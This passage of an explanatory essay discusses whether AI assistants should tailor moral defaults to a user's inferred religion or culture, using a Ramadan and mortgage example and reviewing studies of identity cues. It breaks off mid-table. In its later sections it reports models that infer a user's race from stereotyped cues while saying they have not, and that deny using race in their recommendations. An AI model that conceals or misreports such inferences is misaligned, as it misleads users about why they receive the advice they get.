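# Personalizing AI moral defaults to a user's inferred community

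## What it means to tailor an assistant's moral defaults

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer many questions with a moral side, from how to divide an inheritance to whether to report a colleague. Users seldom tell the assistant which moral outlook to answer from, so it needs a default. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, observed that developers have mostly given every user the same default. The alternative is to base it on the religion, culture or subculture the user seems to belong to.

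A user might tell an assistant that Ramadan starts next week and, some messages later, ask whether to take out a mortgage. Most scholars of Islamic law hold that it forbids paying or charging interest, and an ordinary mortgage charges interest. The user has mentioned neither the prohibition nor the interest. The assistant could reply in at least three ways.

- It could give conventional advice: compare the monthly payment with the rent, check the size of the deposit, fix the rate if money is tight. Ramadan plays no part in the answer.
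- It could assume that the user may not pay interest. It would then advise against the mortgage and turn to murabaha, an arrangement in which a bank buys the house and sells it on to the customer at a disclosed mark-up, payable in installments.
- It could give general advice on whether buying makes sense, and name interest-free finance as one option among several, in words that would suit any user.

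*Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl et al., 2026) treats home finance as a question with two correct answers, one conventional and one interest-free. Each is correct within its own *framework*, a body of norms for judging answers right or wrong. The assistant doesn't know which framework applies to the user. The remark about Ramadan fits equally well an observant Muslim who would never sign an interest-bearing loan, a Muslim who is about to remortgage for the second time, and a teacher with no religion who has to move an exam.

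The same three-way choice arises in questions with no moral stakes. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, for whom the answer is brown. A British user would expect black and white, and a general answer describes both balls. The user can correct a wrong guess about footballs with one more question, but a wrong guess about the mortgage could steer them into a decades-long contract or away from buying a house.

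A *moral default* is the moral stance or framing that an assistant uses when nobody has told it which to use. A *general default* is one moral default for every user. Conventional mortgage advice could be a general default, and so could the advice that names interest-free finance as an option, as long as every user gets the same advice. A *community norm* is a rule or expectation about conduct that people in a religion, culture or subculture widely hold, such as the ban on interest.

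A *cue* is anything in a conversation, profile or memory that suggests a user's background, such as the Ramadan remark, a name, a place or a dialect. A user who writes "I am a Muslim" has a *stated identity*. If the assistant concludes the same thing from the Ramadan remark alone, the user has an *inferred identity*. *Implicit personalization* is changing the answer because of an inferred identity without being asked to. Even a stated identity doesn't establish what the user thinks about interest.

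Two related cases fall outside the problem. If a user explicitly asks for an answer according to Islamic law, the assistant can follow that instruction and doesn't need a default. A user may also choose an assistant built for Muslims. Kirk and colleagues distinguish choosing between assistants from personalization, in which one model adapts to the person using it.

### Where a default comes from

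A language model generates the mortgage answer piece by piece, and nobody writes it in advance. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, based on its training. The default is what this process tends to produce when the user has given no direction, and several layers of work shape it.

The bottom layer is the text the model first trains on. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of this text is in English and a few other well-resourced languages, so a model has probably read far more about Christmas than about Diwali. The paper cites several studies in which models fell back on Western norms when judging moral dilemmas or giving advice. In one, the models could recognize that countries differ in their values but did not adjust their advice to match.

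Developers then train the model on feedback. People compare or rate its answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Kirk and colleagues complained in 2024 that most of this work had relied on ratings from fewer than a hundred people, who followed guidelines from a handful of developers. If those raters found it odd for an answer about mortgages to mention religion, the model would learn to leave religion out.

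Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Developers can also use such a document in training. Anthropic trains Claude on texts that fit *Claude's constitution*, on examples of good answers to difficult questions, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets rewarded for good results. Anthropic warns in the constitution that Claude's behavior may not always reflect the document, and OpenAI makes a similar admission, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

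The remaining layers are text added after training. System instructions are directions that the company, or a business building on its model, places ahead of the conversation. An Islamic bank could use them to make its assistant discuss only interest-free products, so the assistant wouldn't have to guess about any user. Memory works in much the same way, but its contents concern one user. For *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) built two versions of memory. The 992 participants sought relationship advice on five consecutive days. In one version, software summarized each participant's conversations at the end of the day and put the running summary into the next day's system instructions. In the other, a model turned an intake survey into a short written portrait, with a score of four out of five on one scale becoming "often stays on task".

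Kirk and colleagues use a formula to show how information about the user changes a model's predictions. An ordinary model gives the next word a probability that depends on the words before it, p(w<sub>t</sub> | w<sub><t</sub>). A personalized model uses p(w<sub>t</sub> | w<sub><t</sub>, U<sub>i</sub>), where U<sub>i</sub> stands for the particular user. The formula does not distinguish between what the user declared and what the system guessed, although most of the moral argument depends on that distinction.

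A general default, then, results from choices and accidents, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Elbadry and colleagues put 304 finance questions to twelve models, after removing every term that would reveal a framework. Each question had four possible answers, one correct and one incorrect from each of Islamic and Western finance. With the questions in English and no cue about the user, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose an Islamic answer 84% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, did so 4% of the time. The models had to pick one answer, and no answer presented both frameworks, so either model might be less one-sided in free conversation.

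### What an assistant can tailor

An assistant can adjust four separate parts of its reply in response to the Ramadan remark. It can change the tone, by wishing the user a blessed month or writing "murabaha" instead of "cost-plus sale". It can change which facts it mentions, for instance by adding that some banks offer home finance without interest. It can change which considerations it weighs, so that the religious ban on interest counts against the mortgage and perhaps outweighs a lower monthly cost. And it can change the verdict, from "yes, if you can afford it" to "no".

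The dispute is mainly about considerations and verdicts rather than tone. Kirk and colleagues suggest that users might have complete freedom over things like style and reading level, because these pose few risks to anyone else. A misplaced Ramadan greeting is merely awkward, and an unneeded sentence about murabaha takes a few seconds to read. But an assistant that counts the ban on interest as a reason has decided, without being asked, that the ban applies to the user. Users can see a verdict and object to it, but a change in how much each consideration counts is harder to notice because the reply still reads like ordinary advice.

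An assistant can convey a moral judgment through its choice of facts. If it describes only interest-free products or only conventional loans, it has more or less judged, by omission, whether the user should borrow at interest. Leaving religion out is therefore not enough to make the conventional answer the cautious one.

Different vocabulary can also make the same advice look different. Elbadry and colleagues discarded 78 of their 430 candidate questions because the Islamic and Western answers led to the same economic outcome under different names. They give the example of a diminishing musharaka, a partnership in which the customer gradually buys out the bank's share of the house, and a shared-equity mortgage with identical payments and risks. The legal form may still matter a great deal to a believer. The frameworks do differ in substance on late payment. Under the Islamic standards in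 the study, the penalty goes to charity and does not compound, while under the American consumer-credit rule, the borrower owes late fees and accrued interest.

### From a cue to an answer

Tailoring the mortgage answer to a community involves a series of steps, and each can go wrong on its own.

1. The assistant receives a cue, here the remark about Ramadan. It may come from well outside the current conversation: Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May that the default ChatGPT would draw on past chats, uploaded files and, for users who connect it, Gmail.
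2. The cue supports a guess about community. "Probably Muslim" is a reasonable guess and may be false.
3. Something has to determine whether to act on the guess. The assistant could ignore it, ask the user, or let it change the answer.
4. If the guess is to count, the assistant needs norms to go with it. "Muslim" has to become a particular rule about interest, in somebody's version, with or without exceptions.
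5. The assistant gives an answer, in which the norms may affect anything from the greeting to the verdict.
6. The user reacts, by thanking the assistant, correcting it or dropping the subject, and the reaction becomes new evidence about who the user is.

These are steps in an analysis, and a model need not carry them out one at a time. Elbadry and colleagues could observe only the prompts and the answers when they placed short phrases such as "During Ramadan" or "before Iftar" (the meal that breaks the fast) in front of their finance questions. The share of Islamic answers rose by an average of 27 percentage points across the twelve models, which shows that a passing remark can move a model from one framework to the other. This does not establish whether the models made anything like a guess about the user or whether words about Ramadan simply made words about Islamic finance more likely.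 Elbadry and colleagues also state explicitly that the cues do not establish which framework a person prefers.

The user's reaction is easy to misread. Suppose the assistant gives the interest-free answer, and the user, who was only curious about house prices, says thanks and leaves. A memory system like the one Akbulut and colleagues built might then record that the user is interested in Islamic home finance. The next time the user asks about money, the assistant would start with a stronger cue than before, but that cue would have come from its own earlier guess.

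## The case for and against following the user's community

A developer that bases moral defaults on the user's community needs a reason to give that community a say in the answer. The most ambitious reason begins with moral uncertainty. For the user who mentioned Ramadan and then asked about a mortgage, the argument goes like this:

1. The assistant does not know which morality is right, so it does not know whether paying interest is wrong.
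2. Practices that have lasted for centuries carry knowledge that people gained by trial and error, some of which nobody can now put into words.
3. Anyone who departs from such a practice risks harms that they cannot foresee.
4. The assistant should therefore defer to established practice when it gives moral advice.
5. The practice to defer to is that of the user's own community, so a Muslim user should get advice that avoids interest.

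The steps become weaker as the argument proceeds, and the last one hardly follows from the others at all.

### Moral uncertainty

The argument's first step, that someone can know the relevant facts and still be unsure what morality requires, is hard to deny. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) begins with Alice, who could spend £20 on eating out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about the nets, but she doesn't know whether she has to give the money because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. The people who choose a language model's default can certainly be uncertain in this way, whether or not the model can.

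This uncertainty does not by itself favor any community. The default rule in the book is to choose the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to one moral view. The decision-maker multiplies the option's choiceworthiness on each view by their *credence* in that view, meaning how likely they think it is to be correct, and adds up the results:

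EC(A) = p(T<sub>1</sub>) × CW<sub>1</sub>(A) + p(T<sub>2</sub>) × CW<sub>2</sub>(A) + …

Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 10% chance that paying interest is gravely wrong, and scores that wrong at −100. Interest-free finance costs somewhat more, which the adviser scores at −5 whether or not paying interest is wrong.

| | Interest is gravely wrong (10%) | Interest is permissible (90%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
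|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional mortgage | −100 | 0 | −10 |
| Interest-free purchase | −5 | −5 | −5 |

On these invented figures, the interest-free purchase comes out ahead, as it would for any credence above 5%. But the calculation includes nothing about the person asking. Applying moral uncertainty directly therefore gives the same cautious default for everyone, and the adviser would have to steer a Muslim, an atheist and the teacher with the exam away from the mortgage.

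The caution doesn't reliably favor custom either. In another of the book's examples, Harry thinks it fairly unlikely that animals matter morally. If they do, eating meat is seriously wrong, and if they don't, he loses only a little pleasure by having a vegetarian dinner. The vegetarian dinner therefore looks like the better choice, even though most communities eat meat. Similar reasoning suggests giving away a good part of one's income, which few communities expect.

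MacAskill and colleagues then complicate their own example. Buying meat leads farmers to raise more animals, some of which have fairly happy lives, and on some views that counts in favor of buying it. They conclude that nobody can get from moral uncertainty to practical advice without first working out how much credence each view deserves. To keep the discussion manageable, they also assume that the different views can be compared on a single scale, which is a large assumption when the table's two columns concern obedience to God and monthly payments.

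The user's background could still be relevant, because the user will sign the contract and so perhaps the user's credences are the ones that matter. The book leaves open whether the rule should use the credences people have or the ones they ought to have. If it uses the ones they have, the ban on interest probably gets more weight for a Muslim user than for an atheist. But steps two to four are then unnecessary, because the argument rests on what this particular user believes, and the user can report that better than the assistant can guess it.

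### What the age of a practice proves

The classic statement of the second step is in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), in which the British politician Edmund Burke defended inherited institutions against reformers who trusted their own reasoning. He wrote that each man's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations, and of ages".

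*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), an essay by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, gives a modern version of the idea. It cites research showing that people rely on rules and techniques handed down by their culture without necessarily understanding why these work. People also have trouble telling an important rule from a silly one, since breaking either brings the same disapproval. The ban on interest, for example, may have protected poor borrowers from debts that grew faster than their incomes, even if those who obeyed it thought only of God's command. People who drop the rule because they find the stated reason unconvincing could lose the protection too.

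That is a reason to take old practices seriously, but a much weaker reason to defer to them, because a practice can survive without being just or even useful. The same essay lists coercion, the self-interest of powerful people and inertia among the things that keep social rules going. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, had already noted that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilize bad behavior. Slavery lasted for thousands of years. Enslaved people knew very well what was wrong with it, but their knowledge had no weight in the process that preserved it.

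The third step also has a gap, since keeping to a practice can do unseen harm too. A family that refuses to borrow at interest in a city where no bank offers an alternative may rent for life. The people who developed the rule could not have tested it in a modern housing market. It would also be odd to attribute to Burke a rule of always deferring to established practice. He thought that liberties and restrictions "vary with times and circumstances" and that no abstract rule could settle them, and he supported both the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89 and the American Revolution.

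Someone who accepts deference still has to choose which practice to defer to. Lending at interest and prohibiting it are both ancient practices. Christian churches once condemned usury, and most later accepted ordinary interest. Both practices have lasted for centuries, so their survival is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

The fifth step depends on who is asking, but a user's religion is not evidence about whether interest is wrong. The assistant's training data already includes much of what Muslim scholars have written on the subject, and their arguments are just as good when the user is an atheist. If centuries of Islamic practice are a reason to advise against the mortgage, that reason applies to every user.

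A defender could reply that the evidence for a practice comes from particular surroundings, and that the practice works best for people who live in them. A rule against interest is easier to keep where relatives give each other interest-free loans to buy houses. The user's surroundings do matter in that case, but the assistant can learn very little about them from a remark about Ramadan, and it could ask whether the family might help.

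### The user's own commitments

Two other reasons for tailoring do not depend on the wisdom of tradition. The first is respect for what the user has already decided. A financial adviser whose client has decided never to pay interest should work within that decision, whatever the adviser thinks of it. The second is that a general default requires more explanation from some users than from others. An observant Muslim may have to bring up interest every time the conversation turns to money, while users whose outlook matches the default never have to explain themselves.

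However, respect is due to the user's own commitments, and a guess about membership does not establish them. Even if nine in ten Muslims avoided interest, this user might be the tenth, and people who reject a norm of their community deserve as much respect as those who keep it. The assistant can instead address the uneven effort by mentioning interest-free finance to everyone who asks about a mortgage and remembering any preference a user states.

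### Communities that shape their own assistants

The other reason comes from Leibo and colleagues' 2024 *appropriateness theory*, which is about how people know what to do in a given setting. They define a norm as behavior that people encourage through a widely shared pattern of approval and disapproval. Norms differ between settings and are often arbitrary. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place in a technical support assistant. On this theory, a good assistant does what is appropriate in its setting, and nobody has to discover a single correct set of human values first.

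The 2025 essay develops the political side. Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would all end up with the same ethics. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, an image they take from the philosopher Richard Rorty, in which courts, customs and habits of compromise hold the patches together. They draw four principles for designing AI from this:

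- Systems should have rich information about the setting in which they operate.
- Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within broader limits set by society.
- Systems should keep adapting as people approve or disapprove of what they do.
- Many overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, should share the decisions.

The second principle comes closest to tailoring, but it lets the community do the tailoring. An Islamic bank does this when it configures an assistant for its customers. If a model infers from one remark that a user is Muslim and then supplies its own version of Muslim norms, its developer has not involved any community. Leibo and colleagues also prefer a range of specialized systems to one system that tries to suit every setting. Users could then choose an assistant, and developers would not have to guess which community they belong to.

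Their first principle is harder to separate from guessing, because the information they have in mind includes the region, cultural practices and local holidays. An assistant in Cairo should take Ramadan into account before suggesting a lunch meeting. But this is information about the city, and many people in Cairo are Coptic Christians, so it doesn't establish what any one resident believes about interest.

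### What general defaults leave out

Two studies from 2026 suggest that existing defaults are some way from neutral, which may weaken the case against tailoring. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 27 models mentioned religion when answering 150 questions about everyday ethics and personal troubles. The questions, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?", did not mention religion themselves. Another model graded the answers, giving full credit for any reference to a religion, a religious practice such as prayer, or a religious leader. The average score was 0.084 out of 1, or about one answer in twelve.

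The researchers compared this with a survey of 1,125 US adults, who each rated ten questions on whether they would expect an answer to contain some reference to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The averages were around 3, which stood for "maybe". Religious people gave higher ratings, but people without a religion also saw moderate relevance. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*, a press release from one of the universities involved, reported this as showing that most people expect religious perspectives, which an average of "maybe" doesn't support.

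The study probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers started with 343 questions, already filtered for topics where religion seemed relevant, and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people and models. Even in the full set, people's expectations correlated only weakly with what models would mention (0.257). The survey also asked what people would expect to hear in a conversation between two ordinary people, which may differ from what they want from an assistant. For example, "How old is the universe?" scored 0.65 for human expectations, converted to a 0-to-1 scale. Many people might expect someone to bring up religion in response and still consider 13.8 billion years a complete answer.

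The paper also has smaller problems. According to its summary, models mention religion more readily for abstract questions than for practical troubles such as grief. But grief is among the higher-scoring topics in the results section and among the lowest-scoring in the discussion. The paper also presents one answer as not mentioning religion, though that answer recommends talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others.

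Still, one answer in twelve is very little when a single mention of prayer would have counted. A bereaved user who hears about therapists and support groups but never about clergy has received a secular answer, which may suit the user but isn't neutral. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) noted that more religion could feel like proselytizing, while none can make secularism the default. Wingate and colleagues suggest that assistants mention religious support as one possibility, or ask whether the user would like it, without assuming that users are religious. Both suggestions would work as general defaults.

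Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found a different kind of narrowness. They built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 user judgments on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, then compared the shares of human and model judgments that found the behavior acceptable. The models came close to the human share when nearly everyone agreed, but when people split almost evenly, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points, and even the best models often settled on one verdict.

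The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Ten values made up 81.6% of the values the models mentioned, while the ten most common human values made up 35.2% of those people mentioned. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the human ones. If someone deciding whether to pay for a brother's graduate school thinks first of what families owe each other, an adviser that keeps returning to autonomy will tend to give that concern too little weight.

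Information about individuals did not fix this. When the researchers told models to answer as a person of a certain age and gender, in one version using profiles inferred from people's other Reddit activity, the results were worse than those of GPT models without a profile. Sampling values that people typically raise about the topic and putting them in the prompt improved the match with human judgments by 64.3%, and it required no information about the person asking. The forum is one English-speaking community, and the models included older ones such as GPT-4o mini, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. But the result shows that a developer can make a default reflect a broader range of values without tailoring it to the user.

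### An average of humanity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that the default should instead reflect the "collective moral view" of ChatGPT's users and, eventually, of humanity as a whole. When the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked him in September 2025 whose morality ChatGPT follows, Altman hesitated over the word "average" but then said it should reflect the "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view", according to the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025).

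The hesitation was justified, because averaging makes sense mainly for quantities, such as how much of one's income to give away. It makes much less sense for the mortgage, since nobody holds a view halfway between "God forbids interest" and "interest is fine". Altman also didn't settle how much each person's view should count. Counting each user equally would favor countries where many people use ChatGPT, and counting each human equally could give gay users everywhere a default that disapproves of them.

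Carlson asked Altman whether he would be comfortable with an AI that was as opposed to gay marriage as most Africans are. "There's a version of that," Altman replied. He thought that "individual users should be allowed to have a problem with gay people", and that if this was their considered belief, the AI should not tell them they were wrong, immoral or dumb, though it might suggest another way to think about it.

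Carlson had asked what the AI should think, but Altman answered by describing what users may think. An assistant can leave a user's disapproval of homosexuality unchallenged without adopting it, and can help a Muslim find interest-free finance without condemning mortgages. Altman was also talking about beliefs that users hold on reflection, which a location or dialect doesn't reveal. Later in the interview, on assisted dying, he said he didn't think ChatGPT should be "for or against things". That is hard to reconcile with following an average of humanity's moral views, since the average would be clearly for or against many things.

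### An answer that both sides accept

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed a default called *maximum equal approval*, which doesn't require averaging moral views. When asked about a controversy, the assistant should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would call a fair presentation of their view, with the same percentage approving on each side. The reason for this default is the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, and it doesn't presuppose that the views are equally good.

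Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a test in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> be an answer's average approval on each side. The researchers first discard any answer if another has higher approval on one side and at least equal approval on the other. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap |s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>2</sub>|. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 political issues, including abortion and gun control. Some answers were the models' ordinary defaults, some argued for one side, and some gave each side a short paragraph. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

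| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's ordinary default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The balanced answer won on 60% of the issues. The defaults of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama pleased liberals more than conservatives, while Grok's had almost no lean on average.

By these figures, an answer that argues the user's side gains about 0.06 in approval over the balanced one, and an answer that argues the wrong side loses about 0.21. As a rough estimate, tailoring therefore raises average approval only if the guess is right more than about 78% of the time. Guessing a person's general politics may not be accurate enough, because many participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others.

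A balanced answer loses more approval in some cases than in others. On abortion, its approval dropped 26% among conservatives, and Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people who object to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there were "not two sides of this coin". High approval on both sides also doesn't make an answer correct. In a society that practiced slavery, for example, an answer's approval would have depended heavily on whether the survey included the slaves.

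Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five, which is few for a question on which dozens of religions and denominations differ. He also allows some tailoring, saying that a user who believes the earth is flat should see the best arguments for that view along with the better ones against it. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers can only approximate neutrality, and maximum equal approval is best understood as one such approximation.

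It also suits some questions better than others. The study dealt with public policy, where a user can read both sides without having to decide. Someone choosing a mortgage does have to decide, and the nearest equivalent for them is probably the third reply described at the start, general advice that includes interest-free finance as an option. Nobody has yet tested whether observant Muslims and people with no moral objection to interest would approve of that reply equally.

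### The relativism objection

Suppose two users with the same finances ask whether they should take out the same mortgage. The assistant says yes to one and no to the other, whom it takes to be Muslim. It seems to be treating right and wrong as dependent on where a person comes from. Burke, despite his respect for custom, attacked that idea in 1788 when he opened the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal. He denounced the "geographical morality" that Hastings's defenders used to excuse conduct in Asia that they would have condemned in Europe.

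Different verdicts do not always amount to relativism. "Keep your serious promises" is one principle for everybody, but it gives different advice to someone who has vowed to avoid interest and someone who hasn't. The difference comes from the vow, and the assistant has to know that the user made one. The appropriateness theory is more open to the charge of relativism, because Leibo and colleagues largely give up the distinction between fact and opinion. They deny that "anything goes", and point to widely shared procedures and to the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. But they defend these limits as practical conditions for living together, not as timeless moral truths. That defense won't satisfy anyone who believes that slavery was wrong even where it was stable.

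Defenders of tailoring usually reply that describing a norm is different from endorsing it. "Most scholars of Islamic law forbid ordinary mortgages" and "If you follow that ruling, you will need another kind of finance" are true for any reader, and neither commits the assistant to a moral position, as "You shouldn't take this mortgage" would. The reply is right about the first two statements, but the assistant could include them in its advice to every user. If it shows them only to users it infers are Muslim, the selection itself conveys a moral judgment.

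## How a model guesses a user's community

An assistant that mentions interest-free finance only to Muslim users has to work out which users are Muslim. Most users never state their religion, so it has to guess from cues, and that guess can change an answer without being mentioned in it.

### What different cues reveal

A cue is informative if it is more common in one community than in others. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's users are Muslim, and that 40% of them mention Ramadan in a given month, compared with 1% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, 20 Muslims and nine or ten other people would mention it, so about two-thirds of those who did would be Muslim. Location can change this estimate. In a city where half the users were Muslim, about 98% of those who mentioned Ramadan would be Muslim.

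These figures are invented, and a language model doesn't have to do any such calculation for a cue to affect its answer.

Names are a common cue because most accounts include one, but researchers tend to test unusually telling names. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), Weeber and her co-authors chose names from North Carolina's voter records that point to one group 90% of the time. Many names are less clear, and an Arabic name may belong to someone whose family stopped praying two generations ago. Dialect is also an uncertain cue because, as Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues point out in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), not all Black Americans speak African American English and not all of its speakers are Black. A question in Arabic may come from a Christian in Beirut, and the language can also change the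 answer simply because the model learned from different texts in Arabic.

Everyday tastes can be enough for a model to guess a user's community. For *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked three open models about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The researchers detected unstated guesses with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict an attribute such as race from the numbers a model computes internally. When the topics were stereotypically Asian, such as miso soup, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral.

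Asking an assistant what it has guessed about a user's community is not a reliable check. When the user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when the user asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Meta's Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Some guesses outweighed what the user had stated. When white or non-binary users of Gemma talked about things associated with another group, the probe classified them as members of that group 56–74% of the time and of their stated group only 24–39% of the time. The study didn't cover religion, but a user who says they are an atheist and then asks for several iftar recipes could plausibly be classified as Muslim.

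Stereotypes also affect models' guesses about what people want. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether leading models could infer users' preferences from past chats. The models were right 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a stereotype and 33.0% of the time when it contradicted one. If the same pattern holds for moral views, the guesses will be least accurate for people who differ from their community.

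A model's memory can preserve a guess long after the user has forgotten the remark behind it. In a pilot for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a model updated a file on a user over eight rounds of conversation, with separate fields for observations, preferences, personality, demographics and predictions. The researchers told it to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. They chose this rule because real memory systems also tend to keep entries, and they acknowledge that it makes the file likely to grow. Under such a rule, "probably Muslim" would remain until the user happened to deny it, and few users would deny an entry they didn't know existed. Data protection law in some places restricts inferences about religion for reasons like this.

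### The causal test

Jin and colleagues represent implicit personalization as a causal graph. The input *x* has a meaning *s* and may also suggest a background *b*. The response *y* always depends on the meaning, and it depends on the background only if the model personalizes:

x → s → y

x → b → y

Personalization exists if a change of background changes the responses while the meaning stays the same:

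P(Y | do(B = b<sub>0</sub>)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b<sub>1</sub>))

The "do" stands for an intervention, in which someone sets the background instead of just observing it. The formula compares probabilities because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

Jin and colleagues had no way to reach into a model and set *b*, so they proposed changing it indirectly:

1. Choose two backgrounds, such as American and British.
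2. Take a question as an American might write it.
3. Rewrite it as a British user might, without changing its meaning.
4. Give both versions to the model and compare the answers.
5. Repeat this with many questions and test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

They tried this on seven models with 1,650 questions, using word pairs such as "color" and "colour". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between paired answers was 0.83 to 0.85, which they counted as personalization in every model. The paper says GPT-4 personalized the most, but its similarity of 0.85 was among the highest, which would mean it personalized among the least. Another test used 518 essay prompts in standard English, African American English and the English of second-language learners. The paper reports a difference in essay quality only for Alpaca, an older open model, though results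 for five of the other six models also met the stated significance threshold.

The third step is the hardest to get right, because a cue usually changes something else in the prompt. Rewriting a question in another dialect changes its grammar, and adding an earlier conversation changes the topic. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, legal or salary advice. They indicated that the user was Black or white through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and also used dialect as a cue for Black users. For each question, they measured how much the model's answer with the cue differed from its answer without any cue.

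If the models were responding to race, different cues for Black users should have moved the answers in similar ways. But the correlation between different kinds of cue for the same group was about 0.66, while the correlation between Black and white users with the same kind of cue was about 0.98. Adding a typically Black name changed the answers in nearly the same way as adding a typically white name. Much of the effect seems to come from adding any name at all, so a study that compares prompts with and without a name could mistake that effect for a response to the user's community. A better test compares two names, or a cue with neutral text of the same kind.

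Weeber and colleagues studied seven models and more than ten million responses and found stronger agreement between cues, though the gaps between groups still depended on the cue. Explicit statements such as "I am a woman" had larger effects than subtler cues. This is a problem for much of this research, which uses explicit labels because they are convenient to test, even though real users may seldom provide them.

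### Real conversations before high-stakes questions

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations from PRISM as cues. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various language models, and records each person's age, gender, ethnicity, religion and place of birth. The researchers put every conversation before each of about 530 questions and gave the combined text to two open models, Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The questions concerned five uses in which the answer shouldn't depend on who is asking.

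| Use | Example | Some of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Whether to see a doctor about a headache | Both models recommended care more often to most non-white groups than to white users, and less often to older users |
| Legal information | Whether a landlord may raise the rent without notice | Llama3 gave women more favorable answers than men |
| Government benefits | Whether the user is eligible | Both models told women less often than men that they qualified |
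| Politically charged facts | Whether assault weapon bans reduce mass shootings | Hispanic users and women got more liberal answers, and Black and older users more conservative ones |
| Salary | What starting pay to ask for | Most non-white users and older users got lower figures |

The largest average salary difference was just over $400 a year, but in some uses the models answered more than half the questions differently for Black and white users, or for women and men. Answers also differed by religion, on half the questions or more for some groups and uses.

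For yes-or-no questions, the study counted a model as answering "differently" if the probability of "yes" differed between groups by a statistically significant amount. With thousands of conversations, a small change can be significant even if the more likely answer stays the same. About 5% of questions would pass the test by chance. For the medical and legal questions, the researchers chose the versions on which the models were most uncertain, so these answers were probably easier to shift than most.

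The title is also slightly misleading, because the conversations differ in more than the way people talk. PRISM participants were asked to have some conversations about values and others about controversial subjects, and some participants may have stated their identity outright. A devout user might have spent the whole conversation on religion. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation but not its topic. Their results are good evidence that an earlier conversation can affect later answers on unrelated matters, but weaker evidence that the models recognize groups from style alone.

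### Stated and unstated race in recommendations

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested writing style separately from other cues to a user's race. They generated about 120,000 requests for advice on where to study or live in the United States and sent them to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities. Others used features of a dialect, and the rest contained no racial cue.

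The researchers looked up the population of each recommended university or neighborhood and averaged the share of people who belonged to the user's racial group:

Mean share = (1 / number of recommendations) × Σ (people of the user's group in the place / all people in the place)

When users stated their race, it had a large effect on the models' recommendations, except for white users. Interests associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none. The researchers asked each model afterwards whether race had influenced its recommendations. The table shows the mean share for GPT-4o's neighborhood recommendations.

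| User's group | No racial cue | Cue present, model denied using race | Cue present, model acknowledged using race |
|---|---|---|---|
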